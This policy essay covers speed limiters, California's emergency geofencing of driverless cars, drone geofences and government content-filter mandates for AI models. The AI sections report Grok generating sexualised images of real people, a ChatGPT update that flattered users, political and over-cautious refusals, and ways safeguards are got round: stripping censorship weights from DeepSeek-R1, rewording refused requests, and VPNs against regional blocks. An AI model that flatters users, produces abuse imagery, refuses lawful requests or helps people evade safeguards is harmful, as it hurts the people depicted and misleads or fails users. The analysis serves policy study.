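The largest American trial put active ISA in about 500 of New York City's own vehicles. The device cut acceleration once a vehicle was 11 mph over the posted limit, and drivers could press a button to override it for 15 seconds. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024), in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation*, compared 270 of these vehicles with 270 similar ones that had no device, for 60 days before and after activation. They counted only the time when a vehicle was going no slower than 5 mph below the limit, because only then could the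 driver reasonably have been speeding.

The share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell from 3.17% to 1.14% in vehicles with the device. In the others it rose from 3.13% to 3.43%. The effect was largest on fast roads:

| Posted limit | With device: before | With device: after | No device: before | No device: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.70% | 0.35% | 0.65% | 0.68% |
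| 30 mph | 3.47% | 1.58% | 2.36% | 2.36% |
| 35 mph | 13.56% | 4.86% | 10.21% | 9.49% |
| 40 mph | 9.09% | 4.20% | 10.20% | 10.89% |
| 45 mph | 4.29% | 0.98% | 5.13% | 5.31% |
| 50 mph | 5.38% | 0.98% | 5.66% | 6.55% |

This is good evidence that the device itself works, but weaker evidence about safety, because the trial measured speeding and not crashes. Time spent up to 11 mph over the limit did not change, and 36 mph on a 25 mph street is fast enough to kill a pedestrian. The drivers were also city employees in vehicles that the city tracks live, so private motorists may behave differently.

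A separate test covered 130 vehicles that the city had picked because of their tickets and speeding alerts. Their severe speeding fell by 49%, but the test had no control group and the data covered only 30 days before and 30 days after the devices took effect. Because the vehicles were chosen for their past speeding, some would probably have slowed down anyway. Milder speeding, below the point where the device acts, rose slightly.

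Drivers in the first 50 cars used the override hundreds of times in four months, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023). That is roughly once a week per car at most. In 2024 the city's fleet department planned to expand the programme to 2,100 vehicles (DCAS, 2024). A tighter setting on London buses had a similar result. The share of time buses spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.91% to 0.95% on one route and from 17.77% to 3.32% on another.

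### From speed to deaths

To get from speed to deaths, researchers often use the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed from changes in Sweden's speed limits. If the mean speed of traffic on a road changes from *v<sub>0</sub>* to *v<sub>1</sub>*, the number of fatal crashes changes from *F<sub>0</sub>* to

*F<sub>1</sub> = F<sub>0</sub> × (v<sub>1</sub> / v<sub>0</sub>)<sup>4</sup>*

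If mean speed falls by 5%, say from 60 mph to 57, then *F<sub>1</sub> / F<sub>0</sub>* = 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.81, which means about 19% fewer fatal crashes. Nilsson used an exponent of 3 for crashes with serious injuries and 2 for all injury crashes. Speed has these effects because a faster driver has less time to avoid a crash and hits harder.

The exponent is an average over many roads. In 2009 Rune Elvik, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, pooled the available studies and estimated it at about 4.1 for fatal crashes on rural roads and motorways and 2.6 in towns, though the estimate for towns has a wide margin of error. At 2.6, the same 5% fall in speed gives about 12% fewer fatal crashes. The model also predicts the same percentage reduction in crashes whether traffic slows from 100 to 95 km/h or from 40 to 38. Elvik later found that an exponential curve fitted better,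 *F<sub>1</sub> = F<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>β(v<sub>1</sub> − v<sub>0</sub>)</sup>*, where *β* is a constant and the percentage reduction depends on how many km/h traffic slows by. On that curve, a 5% cut in speed prevents a larger share of fatal crashes on a fast road than on a slow one.

The model uses the mean speed of all traffic, so it is a poor fit for a limiter in a few hundred cars. Suppose the New York device cut speed by 8 mph during each second of severe speeding it prevented, and the vehicles averaged 30 mph over the time counted. Their mean speed would fall by about 0.16 mph, or half a percent, and the model would predict only about 2% fewer fatal crashes. That estimate is probably too low, because those seconds were the most dangerous and a mean gives them no extra weight.

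Forecasts for whole countries are much larger. PROSPER, an EU-funded project, projected 19% to 28% fewer deaths in six countries if ISA spread through the market and 26% to 50% fewer if governments required it. The projections are based on models in which drivers leave the system on.

### The impaired-driving requirement

The 2021 US infrastructure law ordered NHTSA to write a standard for technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the car's operation. The system may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol, or both, but it must do so passively, without asking the driver to blow into a tube. NHTSA's deadline was November 2024, and carmakers would have two to three years to comply after the final rule. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that NHTSA had not issued a final rule by late October 2026.

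The law calls for a decision inside the car, and neither requires nor forbids a remote connection. Opponents call the technology a kill switch, which suggests that an official could shut down a car from a distance. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject that reading. In November 2023 the House of Representatives rejected, by 229 votes to 201, an amendment from the Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie to cut off the technology's funding. It rejected another in January 2026, by 268 to 164.

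Error is the more serious problem. Fix reports NHTSA's warning that a system with 99.9% accuracy could still make millions of mistakes a year. Suppose one trip in 500 has a drunk driver and the system is right 99.9% of the time for both drunk and sober drivers. In a million trips, it would stop 1,998 of the 2,000 drunk drivers. It would also stop 998 sober ones, so a third of the people it stopped would be sober. Some of those sober drivers would be on the way to hospital or stuck somewhere unsafe. Drunk driving kills around 12,000 Americans a year, so a system that worked could be worth many false alarms, but it would need a quick way for a sober driver to get moving again, which drunk drivers could also try to use.

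### Objections from drivers

Fix (2026) asks in *The latest 'solution' to reckless driving could limit freedom* why someone so dangerous that the state must control his car is still allowed to drive. Supporters of speed limiters answer that many people keep driving after losing their licence, and that jail costs far more. In Virginia, offenders who can choose between a limiter and a licence that covers only commuting tend to pick the limiter. They find it less restrictive, which answers the complaint about freedom fairly well.

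It does not address her other worry, that New York could later lower its threshold from 16 tickets to ten. Illinois already starts at two offences, though these are not the same as camera tickets. Requiring a limiter for everyone needs a different justification, because most drivers have done nothing to lose the choice. The usual one is that speeding endangers other people, who did not agree to the risk. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, surveyed 1,802 American drivers. It found that 51.5% considered a limiter that prevents speeding acceptable, while 63.8% considered one that only warns acceptable.

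Drivers also fear being unable to accelerate out of danger. The European override almost completely meets this objection, but it also lets people speed whenever they like. Virginia's extra 5 mph would do little for someone trying to overtake. A device that only cuts power will not brake suddenly when it has the wrong limit, but a car coasting down to 35 mph on a 65 mph highway is still a hazard to the drivers behind it. Systems with stricter overrides therefore need more accurate maps.

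### When officials can change the limit

Operators can already change the speed limits on rented scooters and e-bikes remotely. They draw zones on a map, and a scooter's controller reduces the motor's top speed when its satellite position falls inside one. In November 2021 Paris had operators limit scooters to 10 km/h in about 700 such zones. In June 2025 New York City told Lyft, which runs the Citi Bike scheme, to lower the top speed of its electric bikes from 18 to 15 mph, and Lyft did so across the fleet. Low caps can have the side effect of moving riders onto the pavement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that riders were more likely to use the pavement in Washington, where scooters could do 10 mph, than in Austin, where they could do 20. Other differences between the cities may have contributed, but riders who cannot keep up with traffic have an obvious reason to leave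 the road.

New York's fleet managers can likewise change a single vehicle's settings remotely, and Yahoodik and colleagues suggest doing so for drivers who misuse the override. So far the city has made only modest changes. It lowered the threshold from 11 to 10 mph over the limit, partly to spare its drivers camera tickets, and it makes exceptions for roads where traffic runs far above the posted speed. Remote control also lets managers correct a wrong limit without calling the vehicle in.

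The same flexibility takes the decision away from the legislature and makes the limit harder to check. Everyone who passes a speed limit sign can see it, and a driver can photograph it and contest a ticket. People on the road can't see a number in a database this way, and a mistake in it affects every car on that road at once.

In Europe, carmakers must keep speed-limit detection reliable for 14 years after a car is built and offer map updates, which are free for the first seven years and may be sent over the air. Editing the map can therefore change what the car displays, or when it cuts power, even if the road sign stays the same. As protection, the rules let drivers override the system and inspectors check which version of the map a car has. They also bar the car from keeping or transmitting a record of speeding incidents beyond what the system needs. If a later law removed the override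 alone, drivers would have to obey the limits in each map update. Driverless cars have no driver to override the system, and California has already given its regulators the power to limit their speed and the size of their fleets.

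## Live commands to driverless cars and drones

Since 1 July 2026, police officers, firefighters and emergency dispatchers in California have been able to clear driverless cars from an area by sending the operating company an emergency geofencing message. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map, such as one marking a zone where rented scooters slow down. The power comes from Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, and the California DMV included it in the permit rules it adopted on 28 April 2026.

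The legislature acted after public-safety officials in San Francisco complained about driverless cars. A power cut there on 20 December 2025, before the law took effect, illustrated the problem. With traffic signals out, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

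### One order, step by step

Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the officials who may send a message include but are not limited to dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. In California, "peace officer" covers university police and parole officers as well as city police. The sender does not need a particular rank or a supervisor's approval.

The sender can issue a message only in an emergency, which the statute defines as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The message must include the location, for example as an address, junction or coordinates, and the initial length of the closure, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The sender can use any common means of communication and does not have to give a reason.

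An agency that wants to send messages first notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply whatever the agency needs. A town that signs up after a wildfire starts could wait six weeks for working instructions. Signing up is also the company's best chance to learn which senders are genuine, because the statute does not require messages to carry a code or signature.

Once a message arrives, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, and it can choose how to do so. Waymo already keeps its cars off certain roads by editing their maps, as it did after the flood in April. A geofence probably works similarly, with the routing software treating every street inside the boundary as closed. The two-minute deadline applies only to sending the instruction. A car half a mile inside the boundary would need another two minutes to get out at 15 mph, and far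 longer in a traffic jam.

The California DMV's draft rule from December 2025 was stricter. It prohibited driverless cars from operating in a closed area until the agency that had closed it allowed them back (California DMV, 2025). Commenters objected that this went further than the statute, and the DMV agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the final rule, a closure ends at its stated time unless an official extends it.

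The change also weakened the company's duty. A company that sends the instruction on time has arguably complied even if one of its cars drives in anyway. Yet the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release that announced the rules, describes the stricter version, in which cars inside must leave, no others may enter, and the company can lose its permit for a violation.

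If a rider is on the way to a closed area, the car will presumably turn away or stop short of the destination. The company does not have to tell the rider why. It must give passengers a way to talk to its staff if something goes wrong, but it has no deadline for answering them.

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, companies must answer officials' calls within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated phone line and through a voice link in each car. The staff who answer must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. They may be outside the United States, since the DMV accepts a foreign driving licence. The legal basis for the voice link is less certain than that for the geofencing messages. Inside Global Tech warns that federal law may override state vehicle design requirements, but it treats the messages as an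 addition to the rules of the road, which states normally write.

Since July, police have been able to write a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer has marked it as urgent. The notice carries no set penalty. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Phil Koopman, who also criticised Tesla's Autopilot remedy, told reporters that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company and that keeping a tally might be motivation enough. The tally would motivate companies only if the DMV acted on it.

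The statute also stops the DMV from renewing or expanding a permit unless the company certifies that it has the phone line, the voice link and the other equipment for officials. This condition does not cover the geofencing duty, which is in a separate subsection. A company that ignored geofencing messages would still risk its permit, but only if the DMV chose to act. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that a later rule adds fines for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

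### The first five months

There appears to be no public record of anyone sending an emergency geofencing message. Officials may have sent some without the public knowing, because the deployment rules require companies to report mileage, system failures and immobilised cars every quarter, but not the messages they receive.

San Francisco closed streets to Waymo in October 2026 for Fleet Week, an annual naval festival. The city banned pick-ups and drop-offs near parts of the northern waterfront and put much of the Embarcadero off limits, according to Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that officials based the restrictions on "lessons learned" from a traffic meltdown on 4 July. The city plans for Fleet Week every year, so it is not a sudden, unexpected occurrence, and the closure was probably made under some other arrangement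 with the company.

Complaints about blocked emergency crews have continued. In July NHTSA told robotaxi companies to stop their cars getting in the way and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). San Diego's city council called for more safeguards in September (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). A geofence may not help much in such cases because it only works on cars that can still drive. During the December power cut, an order to leave would have gone to cars that had already stopped because they could not handle the junction ahead, so the 30-second phone line would have been more useful.

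### The DMV's power over whole fleets

California's DMV can restrict a company's permit for as long as a problem lasts. It can cut the number of cars, limit their speed, area, road types or hours, keep them off the road in bad weather, or require a person on board. Before April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. By August 2023, cars run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had blocked emergency crews, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet that month. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits.

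Normally the California DMV must give 30 days' notice of a restriction. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is finished. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime, and the DMV's director or a member of its staff decides the case.

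The November motorway ban on Waymo was an immediate restriction of this kind. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo can still test on motorways with a specialist in the car. The ban was in force for six days before the DMV announced it, and it will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo offered motorway rides in five areas, two of them in California, so its wider pause also stopped them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

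The rules also let the DMV immediately suspend any cars under an open federal recall of their driving software, which gives a company a reason to finish a fix before it files the recall. If driverless cars go on sale to the public, the maker must not let a car drive itself until the owner has installed the latest safety and map updates, so an owner who refuses an update would have to drive.

### Drones

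The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can close airspace at short notice, such as over a wildfire or a stadium, but its order goes to pilots, not to their drones. For years, any restriction built into a drone came from its manufacturer. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the small drones flown in the United States, programmed its aircraft to stay out of sensitive areas, such as those around airports. A pilot who had the FAA's permission to fly there still had to get DJI to unlock the drone.

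In January 2025 DJI removed most of these barriers in the United States. Its app now shows the FAA's own zones and a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that the pilot is legally responsible for the flight and that the FAA had never required geofencing. Days before the change, a private drone had torn a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, in airspace that the FAA had closed. DJI's argument about responsibility is reasonable, but the public can't rely much on a voluntary limit, since DJI installed the barriers without an order and could remove them without anyone's consent.

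Under Chinese regulations in force since January 2024, drones need approval to enter controlled airspace, which includes everything above 120 metres and lower airspace around sensitive sites. A mandatory product standard that took effect that June requires small civil drones to have an electronic fence to keep them out of areas where they may not fly. Air traffic authorities can also add temporary controlled areas. The local government must announce these 24 hours ahead for major events, or 30 minutes ahead for urgent tasks, which include disaster relief, counter-terrorism and "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing unrest.

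This gives the Chinese state far more control over private drones than American officials have. It also requires a public announcement of each closure, a safeguard that California left out. A fire crew cannot wait 30 minutes for a closure, but a Californian official could publish the closure when sending it.

### Four hard cases

The legislature had a burning house in mind, where the emergency is obvious, the area is small, and the closure makes a few riders take a detour. A wildfire is harder, because some people have no car and may be counting on a driverless taxi to get them out. The statute has no exception for cars collecting evacuees. An official can draw the boundary to leave an evacuation route open, but has to remember to do so, probably in a hurry.

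A police raid may or may not qualify. A gunman barricading himself in a flat is a sudden emergency, but a dawn raid that detectives have planned for a month is not unexpected, at least to the police, so a message sent beforehand would be hard to fit within the definition. The company could not tell the two cases apart, because the message need not include a reason. Police may also prefer not to send one, because staff at a private company, possibly in another country, would then know where to expect something.

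The definition is hardest to apply to a lawful protest. A march announced in advance is neither sudden nor unexpected, and if it harms nobody it does not threaten life or property, so on a fair reading the statute gives no power to close the streets around it to driverless cars. But the officer on the scene decides, and the definition includes damage to property, so a broken window or a report of one might be enough. Some protests are dangerous, as in June 2025, when people at protests in Los Angeles set several Waymo cars on fire and the company withdrew from the area.

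The same kind of order can be used to limit news coverage of a protest or attendance at it. During the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, the FAA closed about 37 square miles of airspace at the request of the police, who cited safety. In recordings the Associated Press later obtained, officials acknowledged that the aim was to keep news helicopters away. Driverless cars also carry cameras, and they can take people to and from a demonstration. Closing streets to robotaxis would barely affect turnout while most traffic still has human drivers, but it would reduce turnout much more in a city where most people travelled by robotaxi.

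Apart from the definition of an emergency, the statute would do little to prevent such misuse. It sets no maximum area and no limit on how often an official can extend a closure. The company has two minutes to comply and no procedure for objecting, and the public may never learn of the order. By contrast, a company that the DMV restricts gets a hearing within weeks. Skipping the hearing makes sense for a one-hour closure, but it is much harder to justify when an official keeps extending the closure for days.

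In the last case, a passenger is inside the area when the order arrives. An order to leave usually helps by taking the passenger away from danger. But the message specifies only the area, without a safe route out, so the car may have to choose between a blocked street and one full of smoke. An official can also ask the company to immobilise a particular car. The statute requires staff to be able to do this, but it does not clearly require them to comply and has no rule for a car with someone inside.

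*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a May 2026 post by a rider who described feeling "utterly helpless" in a Waymo that drove through motorway cones and kept moving. A passenger in a stopped car can at least try to get out, but that could be dangerous on a motorway or near a gunman, and the official giving the order may not know that anyone is inside. The company's staff should know and can tell the official, but neither the statute nor the deployment rules require them to.

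## Content-filter mandates for AI models

A content-filter mandate is a government requirement that an AI model refuse certain requests or withhold certain output. Like a speed limiter, it restricts in advance what a product will do, but a filter has to classify content rather than enforce a fixed number. For example, it has to determine whether a picture shows a real person, or whether a question about a protest threatens public order. The maker has to turn the legal wording into software, and its choice of software affects how well the rule works and how easily somebody can change it later.

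### How makers build a filter

Retraining changes a model most deeply. Engineers collect examples of requests that the model should refuse and reward it for refusing them, which changes the weights. They may also remove unwanted material from the training data. Every copy of the retrained model then carries the restriction, including downloaded ones. Retraining takes a lot of computing, and engineers have to test the whole model again because training can unintentionally change other behaviour, as it did when OpenAI's update made ChatGPT flatter its users. To lift the restriction, the maker has to restore the old weights or train again. Outsiders can also remove it from a model they have downloaded. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how some did this by removing the parameters most associated with censorship from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The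 altered model answered political questions and kept most of its benchmark performance.

Changing the system prompt takes far fewer resources. The developer adds a line of instructions, such as one against drawing real people nude, and can delete it within minutes. But the model can still produce the forbidden content, and a user may find a prompt that gets around the instruction.

A classifier checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. ChatGPT's website shows an answer only if the model produces one and a separate moderation model does not flag it, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Checking the output can catch a harmful picture that came from an innocent-looking request, but a text service then has to delay its answers or cut them off halfway. The maker also pays to run the classifier on every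 request. Typically the classifier scores each item, and the system blocks those that score at or above a threshold the maker sets. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful items, but also more harmless ones. An engineer can change it in minutes, and users will notice at most that the service has become stricter. Anthropic used a classifier for Fable 5's return in July.

Regional blocking applies a restriction only in some countries. The service works out where a user is, usually from their IP address, and turns on the prompt or classifier if the restriction applies there. This keeps one country's law from restricting users everywhere, and the maker can reverse it by editing a list. Users can easily evade it with a virtual private network, which gives them an address in another country.

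### Grok's images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could give its built-in chatbot, Grok, a photo of a real person, sometimes a child, and tell it to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, and cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

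Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026). In the United States, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores (*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* summarises the responses by country). X had limited its image tools the week before it announced its main changes, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

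The main changes came on 14 January 2026. Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos to show real people in clothing such as bikinis, for any user in any country. X would also stop users generating such images of real people, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. A model has the same weights in every country, so X must have applied at least the regional rule outside the model.

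Only paying subscribers were supposed to have the image tools, but the next morning the Associated Press found that free users could still use the editing tool through X's "Edit image" button and on Grok's own website, according to PBS. The AP did not establish whether the tool would still digitally undress people, but its check showed that changing one route to a model can leave others open.

Under government pressure, X quickly wrote the rules itself and decided which countries counted as places where the images were illegal. Formal enforcement has been much slower. In December 2026 the European Commission still had an open case against X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images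 as low risk. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an inquiry after the reports about Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### The European ban

The outrage over Grok also led to a new law. European lawmakers and member states agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material.

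Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions of the AI Act ban. A maker breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to produce the banned material. The maker of a general image generator also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light. A user breaks the ban only by using an AI system in order to make the material.

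The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests safeguards from which the maker can choose, including refusal training, safe prompt design, classifiers, limits on use and channels for reporting abuse. It also lists the body parts that count as intimate, and excludes cartoons and partly nude pictures that leave those parts covered. X's worldwide rule on bikinis is therefore stricter than the later law. Whether a correction is adequate depends partly on how the maker released the system, for example as open source.

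Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the lower figure applies to small companies. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. Nine of the ten most popular sites were still reachable in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but a small operator abroad will be harder to fine than X.

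Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones. The new ban fills a gap, because the duty to assess risks binds only the largest platforms and so does not cover a small nudification site. Her criticism is stronger for an AI system built into a large platform. Under the new regulation, the Commission's assessment of such a system starts from the platform's own risk reports, and X left Grok out of its reports.

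### A million requests

Makers have to "reliably prevent" the banned output, but neither the ban nor its preamble gives an error rate. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be harmful.

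In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *w* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

*pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)*

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, about 0.98% of the requests it blocks are harmful. Blocking every harmful request would barely change that share. For half the blocked requests to be harmful, the filter would have to block only about one in 10,000 harmless requests.

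A second, slower check can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose the service sends only the 10,098 requests that the first classifier flags to another with the same error rates, and blocks only what both flag. If their errors are independent, the service blocks 98 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones. In practice, the same sorts of picture often confuse both classifiers, so the gain would be smaller.

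People reword blocked requests and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Limiting repeated attempts and suspending the accounts that make them can therefore matter as much as the classifier.

Whether 9,999 mistakes are too many depends on what the filter protects against and how much harm each mistake does. Wrongly rejecting a holiday photo wastes a minute of the user's time, while a fake nude of a schoolgirl can circulate for years. Wrongly refusing a medical or legal question can do real harm. The European fines apply to forbidden output but not to needless refusals, so a cautious maker has a reason to set the threshold for blocking low.

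### China's duty to stop and correct

China's rules restrict much more of what models may discuss. Article 4 of its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, forbids, among other things, content "harming the nation's image" or "undermining national unity and social stability". Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. A draft had given providers three months to retrain, but the final text sets no deadline.

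Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. At the 5% limit, a service that received a million harmless requests could refuse about 50,000 of them.

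The regulator enforces the rules on models already in use. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe its campaign from April to July 2025. The regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable sources of training data, and that companies including 360 had improved the software around their models that recognises and blocks politically sensitive and pornographic material.

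### The American purchasing condition

The US constitution makes it hard for the government to dictate what a private company's model tells the public, but the government has more freedom as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies, which treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological bias, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance on the order that December.

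Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy about facts and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This wording might let a company keep a contested instruction by disclosing it.

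Vendors must hand over their usage policy, model documentation and user guides, and provide a way to report biased output. For sensitive uses, agencies can also ask about system prompts, filters, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. An agency can end the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them, and it lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

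The guidance is fairly mild despite the order's political title. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares it to the treatment of high-risk contracts and notes that "woke" appears only in the order's title. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts little scrutiny. The Department of Energy (2026) has since told its purchasing staff to put the principles into new solicitations and orders.

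The effect on users outside government depends on how vendors comply. A company can give agencies a separate system prompt and leave its public service unchanged. If it finds a single version cheaper to maintain, the government's preferences will also shape the public service, even though the guidance expressly excludes non-government uses.

### Measuring political refusals

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in up to 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize,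 as a Japanese scientist.

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before the 2023 Measures, which fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals. But ChatGLM also came from an academic project, and one early model is weak evidence.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a sharper test on ten models. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. When asked for help with a petition in a Canadian city, Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan. For Chinese cities, it pointed the user towards official channels. These are the refusal rates in English:

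| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express a view. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise support for the government, but 41.7% of requests to criticise it. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors mostly removed posts that could lead people to act together. American models were also more cautious about China, so Chinese regulation cannot be the only cause of the pattern.

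In Chinese, the models deflected without openly refusing in 23% of political answers, compared with about 2% in English, so a test that counts only refusals would miss many deflections. The refusals were also not very robust. On a separate set of requests, such as for help rigging elections, automated rewording got answers to 74.5% of those that Chinese models had first refused in English.

Slant can also arise without any order to a developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a large public training dataset with Chinese state-scripted news and articles from a party-approved app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese portion, shared long passages with this material. The researchers then gave Llama 2, an American open-weight model, extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 examples, it answered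 questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. A government can therefore influence models it does not regulate by publishing a great deal of text.

The refusals in Chinese models seem to come from both training and added filters. DeepSeek-R1 censors political answers even when it runs outside the company's servers, so the behaviour is in its weights. DeepSeek probably added much of it late in training. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1, gave slanted answers to 12.92% of 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1, and refused 0.48%. The researchers chose the prompts for their effect on R1, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, though it is still large.

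There is also evidence of filters separate from the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's hosted Qwen3 Max returned server errors to some sensitive prompts, which suggests that something blocked them before they reached the model. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of filters from those of trained refusals in their own results. The distinction matters to foreign companies that build on downloaded Chinese models, because they get only the trained refusals.

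### Safety filters and control of opinion

A ban on fake nudes and a ban on harming the nation's image both make a model refuse some requests, but they differ most clearly in how precisely they define their target. Two strangers using the European list of body parts would sort most pictures the same way, though they could not tell from a picture whether the person had consented. They would not reach similar agreement about "social stability". Without an agreed target, nobody can count a filter's mistakes or do the million-request calculation. The American principles fall in between, because people can often check whether an answer is accurate, but what counts as an "ideological dogma" may change with the administration.

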